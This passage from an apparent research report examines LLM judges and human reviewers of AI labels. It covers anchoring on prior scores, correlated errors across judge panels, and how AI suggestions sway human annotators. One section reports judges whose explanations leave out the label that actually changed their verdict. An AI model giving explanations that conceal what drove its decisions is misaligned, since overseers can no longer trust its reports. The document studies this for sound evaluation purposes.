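Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores with the third prompt than with the first. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama-3.3-70B's barely moved. Claude's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points, although the texts were identical. The large number of runs makes these averages precise for the 20 texts, but 20 texts are not many to generalise from. The experiment included no earlier scores above the pass mark, so it doesn't show whether a high score would raise later ones.

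A second experiment is closer to one judge checking another. It used 441 human-labelled messages from a system that screens marketing campaigns for prohibited content. An older model had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these mistakes when the prompt left out the older model's label, but only 11.3% when the prompt included it. For the other 219 messages, which the older model had classified correctly, the researchers supplied a wrong label, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%.

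Telling the judge to ignore earlier results worked in one case and failed in another. When the prompt included a warning, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 219 messages was 74.4% whether or not the prompt also contained the wrong label. On a summarisation task, the same kind of warning did not reduce the drop in scores, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made the drop larger. The simplest solution is to leave earlier scores out of the prompt.

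### Reasons that leave out the cause

Judges often output an explanation with their verdict, but the explanation may omit what changed the verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models judge pairs of answers to factual questions and pairs of short stories. They attached made-up labels to each pair, such as "written recently (in 2025)" and "written a long time ago (in 1950)", then swapped the labels. They measured how much more often the judge chose the first answer when it had the favoured label than when it had the other one, and how often the judge's explanation mentioned the label.

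| Judge | Labels | Task | Shift towards the favoured label | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2025 or 1950 | Factual answers | 30 points | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2025 or 1950 | Stories | 71 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 or 1950 | Factual answers | 32 points | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Educated or uneducated author | Stories | 74 points | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Black or white author | Factual answers | 3 points (white) | 46% |

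The shifts are net figures, so verdicts that changed in opposite directions cancel out and the true number of changes may be higher. Labels for the author's gender had little effect on any of the six models.

A preference for recent answers is easier to defend for factual questions, since knowledge improves, than for stories. In either case, an honest explanation would mention the date, but a reviewer who read GPT-4o's explanations would have seen no reference to it.

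Searching the explanations for suspicious words would not solve the problem either. It would miss the bias in the table's first two rows and flag the last, where Qwen often mentioned race but its verdicts hardly changed. All six models are now fairly old, and newer ones may explain their verdicts better, but a project should test this by changing the labels and checking whether the verdicts change.

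### Why nine judges can be worth two

One response to these errors is to ask several models and take a majority vote. The Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic argument for this in 1785. If each voter is right more often than not, and their mistakes are independent, the majority of a large enough group will almost certainly be right.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how far language models meet the second condition. Nine models from seven developers labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair already had labels from 100 people, and the most common label served as the reference. Kohli scored each model's answer 1 if it was wrong and 0 if it was right, then calculated the correlation between the scores of every two models. The average correlation was 0.391, where 0 means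 that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that the models fail on exactly the same items.

A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes. If the errors of *k* independent judges each have variance *v*, their average has variance *v*/*k*. When the errors are correlated, the variance of the average is larger:

(*v*/*k*) × (1 + (*k* − 1) × mean correlation)

The effective number of votes, n_eff, is the number of independent judges whose average would have this same variance. Setting *v*/n_eff equal to the expression above gives

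n_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × mean correlation)

Nine judges count as nine votes if their correlation is 0, but as only one if it is 1. For Kohli's panel, the effective number of votes, n_eff, is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same sort would hardly help, because n_eff approaches 1 / 0.391 as the panel grows. Even a thousand such judges would count as fewer than 2.6 votes.

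The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that if the judges had the same individual error rates but made independent mistakes, the majority vote would have been right on about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. However, a project can't easily rely on the best judge alone, because it needs reference labels to find out which judge is best.

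Even unanimous labels were less reliable than they would have been if the judges' errors were independent. All nine judges agreed on 319 items, and they were right on 90.9% of them. They all chose the same wrong label on the other 29, which independent judges of this quality would almost never do. Disagreement was still a useful warning, as the majority was right on only 63.1% of the items where at least one judge dissented.

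Ambiguous items can't be the whole reason the judges made errors on the same items. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people had chosen the same label, the nine judges were still equivalent to only about 2.7 independent votes. Choosing models from different companies didn't help much. The strongest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

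Newer judges make fewer mistakes, but they more often make the same ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three judges were equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes. Weaker open-weight models made quite different mistakes. Adding five of them to six leading models doubled the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet this mixed panel was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges alone. The effective number of votes measures how much judges duplicate each other's errors, so it doesn't predict a panel's accuracy, which also depends on how good the judges are.

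Ignoring shared errors can also make a comparison between two systems look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 items that ten open-weight judges had voted on. One system came out significantly better in 79% of the samples when they counted every vote as a separate observation, but in only 52% when they counted each item once.

### Errors that people share

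A human reviewer is most useful when their mistakes differ from the judge's. Suppose a judge mislabels 20 of 100 items and a reviewer working alone would mislabel 10. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on about two items. If the reviewer's mistakes all fall on items the judge also gets wrong, both will be wrong on ten. They may share even more mistakes if the judge's labels influence the reviewer.

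Sometimes a cue misleads people but has little effect on the judge. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate, on a five-point scale, the logic of news comments, half of which contained a fallacy. People gave the fallacious comments an average of 3.35 when a label said that a human had written them, 2.53 when it said AI and 2.40 when there was no label. The ratings of three language models hardly changed with the label, so on this task a judge could help to correct its human reviewer.

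*Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, ACL 2026) found that both people and language models rated answers higher when they were labelled as human-written. The researchers took answers to health questions, some by health professionals and some by GPT-4o, and showed the same answers with the label "Human Authored" or "AI-Generated", regardless of who had written them. Forty people without medical backgrounds each rated how far they trusted 12 answers, and their average was 3.80 out of 5 under the human label and 3.67 under the AI label. All eight language models tested also gave higher scores under the human label, and most of the differences were statistically significant.

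Both experiments included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the difference probably has more to do with the task than with the models. Authorship doesn't affect whether a comment's logic is sound, but it is at least relevant to whether a reader should trust medical advice. However, the label can be false. In the health experiment, people and models both gave higher ratings to the answers GPT-4o had written, yet the AI label lowered trust in those answers too.

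Sun and colleagues also tracked the participants' eyes. People looked more at the label when the answer was labelled as written by a human, and more at the answer itself when it was labelled as written by AI. The models' attention weights, which indicate how strongly a model draws on each part of its input, showed a similar pattern, but neither measurement proves what caused the ratings.

The effect on people was only 0.13 points, and nobody in the experiment reviewed a judge's score. But suppose a website wrongly labels a machine-written health answer as human-authored, and a judge scores its trustworthiness. The label would probably raise the judge's score and also make the reviewer a little more trusting and less inclined to read the answer closely, so the inflated score would seem about right.

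## How seeing the judge's label changes a reviewer's answer

A reviewer who accepts a suggested label might have chosen the same one anyway. Researchers therefore isolate the suggestion's effect by comparing people who see the judge's labels with people who work without them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) made this comparison with real language models and hundreds of crowd workers.

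### Two hundred quotes, with and without suggestions

Schroeder and colleagues took 200 quotes, each about a paragraph long, from small-group conversations in New York in 2022 about health and vaccination during the pandemic. Community workers had drawn up 20 themes to look for, such as mistrust of vaccines, or stress and fear. Five crowd workers marked every theme that applied, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

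There were four conditions, and each worker took part in only one:

- The first group saw only the quote and the themes.
- The second also saw GPT-4's labels below the quote, after the words "Suggested tags".
- The third saw the same labels, but the heading said that they came from AI.
- For the fourth, the form itself highlighted GPT-4's labels.

When people worked alone, the majority chose 40% of GPT-4's labels. In the groups that saw those labels, the majority chose 81% to 87% of them. If seeing the suggestions rarely stopped people from choosing a label they would have chosen anyway, then majorities in those groups chose roughly 70% to 80% of the GPT-4 labels that an unassisted majority would have left out. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference.

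Unanimous agreement with GPT-4 also became more common. All five workers chose 8% of its labels when they worked alone, but 38% when the form highlighted them. Labels from Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, were persuasive too. The majority chose 65% of them after seeing them as suggestions.

The suggestions also changed which themes looked important. One theme, "Basing decisions on data", covers people who decided about vaccination by looking at the evidence. The unassisted majority found it in only 4 of the 200 quotes, which made it the rarest of three personal motives. Workers who saw GPT-4's plain suggestions found it in 19, which tied it for second. A health department that relied on the higher count might put more statistics in its leaflets.

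The preprint reports 410 annotators, but the version that Schroeder and colleagues published in the ACL conference proceedings reports 350. The design needed 350, because each of the seven groups (including three for the Llama test and a second set of quotes) labelled 200 quotes five times, and each person normally labelled 20. The higher number may include people from a preliminary test and replacements for workers who didn't finish. Both versions report about 7,000 annotations, so the discrepancy probably has little effect on the results.

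### Scoring the judge against labels it influenced

Researchers often summarise a judge's accuracy with a measure called F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the judge's labels that also appear in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference labels that the judge found. F1 is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either one is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

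Suppose GPT-4 marks a theme in 20 quotes and unassisted people mark it in 10, with 6 quotes in common. GPT-4's precision is 6/20, or 0.30, its recall is 6/10, or 0.60, and its F1 is 0.40. If the people instead see GPT-4's labels and add ten of them to their own, they mark 20 quotes, 16 of them in common with GPT-4, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.80. GPT-4's F1 has doubled, although its labels are the same.

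The real increase was almost as large. GPT-4's average F1 across the 20 themes was 0.47 when measured against the labels of people who had worked alone, and 0.79 when measured against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison.

The averages don't show how much the effect varied by theme. For community organisations providing health education and support, GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.20 against the unassisted labels to 0.76 against the assisted ones. For discussion of life after the pandemic, it was 0.81 against both. Researchers who had only the assisted labels would conclude that GPT-4 was nearly as good at the first theme as at the second. Any statistical correction that used those labels as its reference would be based on the same error.

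Experts might resist a suggested label more than crowd workers, who may have little reason to argue with it. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The LLM Effect* with four specialists in international policy and real GPT-4 labels. The experts assigned topics to each paragraph of long interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one transcript alone and another with GPT-4's suggestions, so every transcript had one set of labels made with suggestions and one made without.

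Seeing the suggestions raised the experts' agreement with GPT-4 from 0.44 to 0.72 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). Measured against the experts' labels, GPT-4's precision rose from 44% to 71% and its recall from 58% to 80%. Its F1 therefore rose from about 0.50 to about 0.75, close to the result with crowd workers. Four experts is a very small sample, but the difference went in the same direction on all four transcripts.

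An earlier stage of the same study suggests that a model can influence the rubric as well as the labels. Two of the experts started from GPT-4's list of 22 topics and reduced it to 12, mostly by merging or deleting topics. The other two worked without GPT-4's list and produced 27. All four then agreed on a list of 20, including five topics that were not on GPT-4's list. One of the five was policing and surveillance, which the experts defended strongly even though it came up in only a small part of the interviews. If all four had started from GPT-4's list, they might not have looked for it.

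### Whether suggestions save time

The crowd workers were no faster when they saw GPT-4's labels. They spent an average of 54 seconds on a quote when they worked alone, 66 seconds when the form highlighted the labels, and about 78 seconds when the labels appeared as text. On a second set of quotes, from conversations in Boston, the average rose from 72 to 84 seconds.

However, the workers who saw suggestions also had to rate how helpful and accurate the suggestions were for each quote. This may account for some or all of the additional time, so the result is weak evidence that suggestions slow people down. It is still evidence against a large time saving, at least on short texts.

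Choi and colleagues report that three experts averaged 96 words a minute alone and 225 with GPT-4's labels, an increase of 133%. This average leaves out a fourth expert, who was interrupted during the work and was slower with the labels (208 words a minute) than without them (250). Including that expert reduces the increase to about 64%. The other three experts' gains ranged from 18% to 280%, and part of this variation may come from the transcripts, since nobody labelled the same one twice.

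The individual figures don't show that the experts who sped up most also deferred to GPT-4 most. For the expert with the 280% gain in speed, agreement with GPT-4 barely rose, from 0.60 without suggestions to 0.62 with them. The interrupted expert's agreement rose from 0.29 to 0.84 with no gain in speed. There were too few experts to rule out a link, but a project can't assume that slow reviewers are judging independently.

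*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller time saving and little sign of anchoring. Two annotators checked DeepSeek-V3's labels for the emotions that 40 short Polish texts might evoke. They agreed with each other, and with the model, on 70% to 80% of labels. When they later labelled without seeing the model's answers, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer. The researchers therefore let them see the model's labels for another 160 texts.

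This is a reasonable choice if the test was representative, but two people and 40 texts are a small sample. The annotators had no definitions of labels such as "delightful" or "compassionate", and they had seen how the model applied the labels before they worked alone. They may have carried its interpretation from the first round into the second.

### When moving towards the judge is an improvement

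None of these experiments proves that suggestions made the labels worse. Schroeder and colleagues had no answer key, and a majority of untrained crowd workers is a rather weak standard for judging accuracy. Someone who has to consider 20 themes for every quote can easily overlook one, so a suggestion may be a useful reminder.

Workers failed 11.6% of the comprehension checks overall, with no significant difference between those who saw suggestions and those who didn't. This is somewhat reassuring, but the researchers had chosen check questions on which nearly everyone agreed in a preliminary test (13 or 14 out of 15 people for the New York quotes). Such questions can identify workers who don't understand the task or aren't paying attention, but are much less likely to detect anchoring on the harder quotes.

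Workers who saw suggestions also said that they understood the New York task better and felt more confident in their answers. This isn't evidence that their labels were more accurate, because a suggestion that matches a worker's vague impression could raise confidence even if it is wrong.

GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more than either agreed with the unassisted workers. Scoring one model's labels against the other's gave an average F1 of 0.62. Both models may have found themes that people missed, or both may have used different definitions of some themes, for example by counting any mention of a clinic as "health education and support". In the second case, the suggestions would gradually replace the community workers' definitions with the models'. To check, some of the community workers who wrote the themes could judge a sample of the labels that changed, without being told which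 version came from which group.

Some cases are much easier to settle. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labelled what short texts reveal about the speaker, and an expert later reviewed items on which they and a language model disagreed. The annotators had not noticed that an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" suggested the speaker was vegetarian, but the model had caught it. Adopting the model's label was an improvement because the expert could point to the words that supported it. The annotators had answered before seeing the model's labels, so the project also had a record of what they had missed.

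#### Teachers and exam questions

Lopes, Kubrusly and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI*, say that a language model made medical teachers more accurate at classifying exam questions by Bloom's taxonomy, which sorts questions by the kind of thinking they require, from remembering a fact to creating something new. Their tool, built on ChatGPT-4, matched the experts' labels on 95 of 100 test questions. That score is less impressive because 81 of the questions belonged to a single category, "apply", and the tool missed all four "analyze" questions.

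Four professors then used the tool, and their final answers followed its recommendation 75.2% of the time. The paper does not compare their accuracy before and after using the tool, so we can't tell whether it made them more accurate. The paper also gives detailed results for only two of the four. The questions came from the 200 that the researchers had used to build the tool, which gave it an advantage it would not have on a new exam.

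When professors rejected the tool's answer, they were right only 29.4% of the time. Lopes and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence. The figure matches 5 of 17 cases from one professor. This count is hard to interpret because the table lists all 17 as cases where the professor disagreed with the expert, whose answers were supposed to define the correct answer.

A low success rate for overrides is also expected when the judge is very accurate. If the judge is right on 95% of items, a reviewer who overrides it at random will be right at most 5% of the time. A reviewer who finds errors much better than chance can therefore still look bad by this measure.

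#### Changing an answer after seeing the verdict

Zheng and colleagues found an early sign of how persuasive a judge can be. They had 58 people, mostly graduate students, choose the better of two chatbot answers. If a person's choice differed from GPT-4's, they showed the person a notice with GPT-4's verdict and reasons, and asked whether the verdict was reasonable. They didn't mention in the notice that the verdict came from a language model.

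When GPT-4 disagreed with people's choices, they called its verdict reasonable in 75% of cases. That 75% is made up of 34% in which they wanted to change their choice and 41% in which they kept it. In the remaining 25%, they called the verdict wrong. These people had already committed to an answer, which may be why they changed their answers less than Schroeder and colleagues' crowd workers did, though the tasks are too different for a firm comparison.

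Zheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's verdicts may help people judge better. This is plausible, since a good argument should sometimes change a person's mind, but the 34% figure doesn't show how many of the changes would have been improvements. People also saw GPT-4's verdict only when their own differed from it, so anyone who had made the same mistake as GPT-4 got no prompt to reconsider.

This one-sidedness would matter if a project let people revise their votes. People and GPT-4 initially agreed on 66% of votes, counting ties. If people had changed their votes to match GPT-4's in 34% of the remaining cases, agreement would have risen to about 78%, whether or not the new votes were better.

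#### When the disagreement was worth keeping

For some labels, the differences between people are part of what researchers want to learn. In *ChatGPT, why can’t anyone afford a house?*, Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) studied social media comments about the housing market. Annotators labelled how much concern each comment expressed, which factors it said affected affordability, and what it said made the situation better or worse. They labelled one set of comments alone, then corrected a language model's labels on a second set.

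In the second round, the annotators agreed with each other much more, and the mix of labels changed significantly. Francis and colleagues found no similar shift in the model's own labels, which should have shifted too if the change came from differences in the second set of comments. This makes it more likely that the suggestions changed how people labelled. The annotators also had more practice by the second round, which could explain some of the extra agreement.

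Francis and colleagues describe the result as an erosion of human subjectivity. Suppose three of five readers think a comment about rent is "very concerned" and two think it is "slightly concerned". The split is useful because it shows that the comment is ambiguous or that readers hear its tone differently. If all five first see the model's label, "very concerned", and accept it, the dataset records agreement on a comment they would have disagreed about.

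The formula for the effective number of votes on a panel of judges also applies to people. If seeing the same suggestion gives five annotators' errors an average correlation of 0.5, their votes count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7 independent votes.

Whether higher agreement is an improvement therefore depends on why reviewers had disagreed. The suggestion may have fixed a mistake if they had overlooked a sentence or misread a number, but it has probably removed information if they had understood the text and interpreted it differently. Agreement rises in both cases, so project staff need to look at the individual labels that changed.

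### What remains after the judge is gone

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested whether people return to their own judgement once they stop seeing an AI's suggestions. They ran three experiments with a simulated AI and an invented disease. Participants looked at pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells and decided whether each sample was positive or negative. For some participants, more dark cells than light meant positive, and for the others it meant negative. Everyone had to pass a practice round first.

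In the first phase, participants classified 60 samples. Those with AI assistance saw a recommendation above each picture. The recommendations were correct for 50 samples and wrong for the other 10, which all had the same mix of colours. In the first experiment, these 10 were all the samples with 40% dark cells. A judge that always overrates a certain kind of essay makes a similar systematic error.

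Everyone then classified 25 more samples without the AI. Five had the mix of dark and light cells that the AI had always got wrong. Another five had equal numbers of each, so they had no correct answer and could show which classification a person favoured.

The first experiment, with 175 students, compared different ways of describing the AI's accuracy. The second, with 198 online participants, tested a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The third repeated the second with 243 people and added a group that received no AI advice. The table shows how often people were wrong on the mix that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are approximate averages of two subgroups.

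| Experiment | Group | Errors in the first phase | Errors in the second phase, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Told that 20% of the advice was wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | Told that 80% of the advice was correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Told nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
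| 3 | Never had AI advice | 4% | 6% |

The third experiment gives the clearest evidence of over-reliance because it included a group that never had the AI's advice. In the first phase, that group was wrong on only 4% of these samples, compared with about a third for people who had the advice. After the AI was turned off, the unwarned group did better but still made four times as many errors as the group that never had advice, a statistically significant difference.

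#### Did the warnings work?

The evidence for warnings is mixed. In the first experiment, people who heard that 20% of the advice was wrong made fewer errors than people who heard nothing, but the difference was significant only in the second half of the assisted phase. People who heard that 80% was correct did not differ significantly from either group. Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate instead of the accuracy rate. This is sensible and takes no extra work, but their direct comparison doesn't show that it works better.

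The general warning reduced errors overall in the second experiment. In the third, which repeated it, warned and unwarned people did not differ significantly in either phase. Vicente and Matute still conclude that the warning gave some protection afterwards, because only the unwarned group made significantly more errors than people who had never had advice. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the warned group's error rate of 15% was not reliably different from either the unwarned group's 24% or the never-advised group's 6%.

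People also followed bad advice when they had a good idea of how often the AI was wrong. In the first experiment, the group that had heard nothing about accuracy estimated the error rate at 22%, which was closer to the true 17% than either of the other groups' estimates. Yet this group made the most errors on the samples where the AI was wrong, so a reviewer can know that a judge makes mistakes and still not know which labels to doubt.

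In all three experiments, the people who followed the AI's bad advice most often also tended to rate it as more helpful. Schroeder and colleagues' crowd workers also rated the suggestions they saw favourably, with an average of 1.24 out of 2 for helpfulness and accuracy. A project that asks reviewers whether they find the judge useful will learn how satisfied they are, but little about whether they catch its errors.

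In the third experiment, people who had worked with the AI were also more likely than people who had never had advice to classify samples with no correct answer in the direction of the AI's mistake. In the first two experiments, warnings made no significant difference to how people classified these samples. This may be the most worrying result for labelling projects, since ambiguous items are often the ones they most want a person to judge.

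#### A learned mistake or less effort?

People might have made these later errors because they had learned the AI's mistaken rule, or because working with it had made them less careful. The pattern of errors favours the first explanation. After the AI was turned off in the third experiment, the unwarned group was wrong on 24% of samples with 60% dark cells, where the AI had always been wrong, but on only 6% of samples with 40% dark cells. Both mixes are equally far from an even split, so carelessness should have increased errors on both. Instead, the unwarned group's 6% error rate on the samples with 40% dark cells was lower than the 13% rate among people who had never had advice. The experiments did not measure motivation or any wider loss of skill.

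The effect is "lasting" only in a limited sense. The third experiment took about 13 minutes on average, and the unassisted phase came straight after the assisted one, so the influence might have faded by the next day. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians changed their decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. This is closer to real work, but a case study can't easily separate the model's influence from other changes.

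Labelling text also differs from judging the colour of cells. Reviewers can check which colour is more common, but they have no such check when a rubric is vague, so the judge's interpretation might influence them more. However, trained reviewers may discuss difficult cases with colleagues and receive corrections, neither of which happened in these experiments. The 24% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for a labelling project.

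Even a short-lived effect would complicate some of the comparisons between assisted and unassisted labels. Choi and colleagues' four experts had all worked with GPT-4's suggestions before they labelled a transcript alone, two while drawing up the list of topics and two on their first transcript. Langner and colleagues' annotators also worked with suggestions first. If those suggestions still influenced people when they labelled alone, their unassisted labels were already shifted towards the model's, and the comparison understates its influence. Schroeder and colleagues avoided this problem by using different people in each condition, and Francis and colleagues avoided it by putting the unassisted round first.

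The same problem can affect an independent sample. A reviewer who spends the morning correcting the judge's labels may still apply the judge's interpretation in the afternoon, even when its labels are hidden. It is safer to give the sample to people who have not worked with that judge, or to have the reviewers label it before they start correcting the judge's labels.

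## Which errors reviewers miss, and when review makes labels worse

Researchers need a task with known answers to find out which mistakes reviewers miss, so Beck and colleagues used ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Experts had already agreed on the correct figures for these tables during the emissions project described earlier. Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 crowd workers in the US to check one suggested figure per table. On a typical screen, workers read that a company's Scope 3 emissions for 2020 were 533, "according to the AI", and had to say whether this was correct.

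The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves instead of using an AI, imitating the kinds of mistakes GPT-4 had made in the emissions project. They scored people's answers on seven of the tables, four with wrong suggestions and three with correct ones.

### Copying mistakes and rule mistakes

How well people did depended heavily on what they had to notice:

| Suggested figure | What the reviewer had to notice | Right answers |
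|---|---|---|
| Wrong: confused digits | The figure is not in the table | 82% |
| Wrong: taken from another year or scope | The figure is in a different cell | About 77% |
| Wrong: breaks the rules on what counts | The rules exclude this figure | 31% |
| Correct, but looks doubtful | Companies can report Scope 2 emissions in two ways | 21% |

Reviewers can find a copying mistake by comparing the suggestion with the table, but this doesn't help when the figure is in the table and the rules exclude it. The reviewers who missed this error had the rules at the bottom of every screen.

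The last row shows the opposite mistake, with 79% of crowd workers rejecting a correct figure. Most crowd workers wouldn't know that a company can calculate emissions from purchased electricity using either the average for its local grid or the particular electricity it has contracted to buy.

A model that grades essays or classifies posts has no figure to copy, so it more often errs in applying the rubric. In AlGhamdi's exam study, for example, the model gave marks for correct definitions that didn't address the question. The 31% is therefore probably a better guide than the 82% to how many of a judge's errors reviewers will catch. But the 31% seems to come from a single table, so the exact figure means little.

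Overall, people handled about 67% of the seven suggestions correctly. Accepting every suggestion would have scored 43%, and rejecting them all 57%. Because no group worked without suggestions, the experiment doesn't show how many of the missed errors people would have made anyway.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found something similar in programming. Its 36 participants worked with a coding agent that sometimes failed visibly and sometimes produced code with silent defects. When participants missed a silent defect, they were often highly confident. Some had run only generic checks, and others had seen evidence of the defect but misread it.

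Expertise reduces reviewers' over-reliance on wrong suggestions but doesn't eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

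### Effort, bonuses and attitudes to AI

Beck and colleagues also randomly varied three features of the task. The first was how much work it took to reject a suggestion. Half the reviewers only had to mark a figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the correct value.

According to the paper's abstract, this requirement reduced engagement and made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions. People who had to enter a value did reject fewer suggestions and miss more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, though the difference was not significant in a statistical model that adjusted for people's characteristics.

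The requirement therefore changed which mistakes people made without making them worse reviewers overall. Having to find the right value may discourage people from reporting an error, but it may also help them notice when a suggestion is right. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another supply the corrections. This would remove the incentive to accept suggestions, but their accuracy figures give little reason to pay for a second group.

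The second feature was whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. This made no clear difference to how people handled the next seven. Three items may be too few to build or destroy trust. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, but had no comparison group that began with wrong ones.

The third was a bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of reviewers, on top of a fee of £1.95. It had no clear effect either. This is a weak test of incentives, because the bonus averaged only 7.5 pence per person and most people could expect to get nothing.

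Reviewers' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than the randomised features did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the reviewers had answered six questions about AI and automation. Sceptics caught more errors than reviewers with favourable views, and were more accurate overall even though they also rejected more correct suggestions. But four of the seven suggestions were wrong, which favoured the sceptics. With a judge that is right 95% of the time, the same sceptics might introduce more errors than they correct.

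Researchers can't randomly assign people an attitude, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results. Still, Beck and colleagues reasonably treat the finding as a warning to AI researchers, who tend to like AI and often check the output of their own systems.

Reviewers spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on correct ones, and the average was the same whether or not they gave the right answer. A project that looks only for suspiciously quick approvals would therefore not find most of the errors that reviewers missed.

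### Marks that are too harsh or too generous

Wrong scores also differ in whether they are too high or too low. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether this difference affects how well teachers correct a mark, and whether it matters who supposedly gave the mark. Each of 1,339 teachers in Greece saw one student's exercise in their own subject, with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, and entered the mark they thought it deserved.

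The suggested mark was always wrong. For some teachers, four of the student's five answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. For the others, only one answer was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too generous. The teachers had a list showing which answers were correct. The researchers chose the suggested mark themselves but randomly attributed it to a colleague or an AI grading system, so the experiment tested only the effect of saying that the mark came from an AI.

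They then measured the average gap between the teacher's mark and the fair mark:

| Suggested mark of 5 | Fair mark | Gap when attributed to a colleague | Gap when attributed to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too generous | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

A teacher who left the mark at 5 would have a gap of 3. Teachers therefore corrected a good part of the error. But a substantial part remained in every group, even though working out the fair mark took only simple arithmetic.

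The paper's main result is that the gap for harsh marks was 22% larger under the AI label. This figure comes from an estimate of 0.30 points, with a wide uncertainty range of 0.10 to 0.50. The estimate adjusts for differences between the teachers, such as their subject, county, education and usual leniency. Adjusting is legitimate, and the unadjusted gap was also larger under the AI label, by 0.20 points, or about 14%.

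For generous marks, the AI label made no significant difference. The adjusted estimate was a reduction of 0.11 points, but the data are compatible with effects from a reduction of 0.63 to an increase of 0.41. That range includes an increase as large as the one for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues report that when they analysed all the teachers together, the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and generous marks, which is better evidence that direction matters.

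Their explanation is less convincing. They attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI grader as competent, but they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague, whether the marks were harsh or generous. The teachers gave these ratings after entering their own marks, so the ratings may partly be justifications of those marks.

The AI label's effect also looked larger among teachers who were younger, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. These differences are uncertain, but they fit Beck and colleagues' finding that people who like AI miss more of its errors.

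Every group of teachers in the experiment saw a suggested mark before marking the exercise. Some teachers might have given the weak exercise a 4 without a suggestion, to reward effort. The results therefore compare the influence of an AI's mark with that of a colleague's, but do not show how much either influenced the teachers.

For labelling projects, the remaining gaps between teachers' marks and fair marks may matter more than the AI label. Giving 5 to both a strong and a weak exercise is an extreme version of the tendency to give middling marks that the Cambridge-led team found in language models. If most teachers' marks fell between the suggestion and the fair mark, the strong exercise ended up with about 6.4 under the AI label and the weak one with about 3.8, a difference of 2.6 points instead of 6. A dataset reviewed this way would still make good and bad work look too similar.

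### Calculating whether review helps

Even a reviewer who catches most errors can make a dataset worse by changing correct labels. The earlier formula for the accuracy of reviewed two-option labels also shows when this happens. With *e* for the judge's error rate, and *u* and *o* again for the shares of wrong labels accepted and correct labels changed, it becomes

error rate after review = *e* × *u* + (1 − *e*) × *o*

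If there are more than two options, the true error rate can be higher, because a reviewer may replace one wrong label with another.

Suppose reviewers miss 30% of wrong labels and change 5% of correct ones. If the judge mislabels 20% of items, review halves the error rate to 10% (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.05).

If the judge is wrong on only 5% of items, the same reviewers leave an error rate of 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 6.25%. In a dataset of 10,000 items, they would fix 350 of the judge's 500 mistakes but add 475 of their own, leaving 125 more errors than before the review.

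Review reduces errors only if the mistakes fixed outnumber the labels spoiled:

*e* × (1 − *u*) > (1 − *e*) × *o*

Rearranging gives the break-even point:

*e* > *o* / (1 − *u* + *o*)

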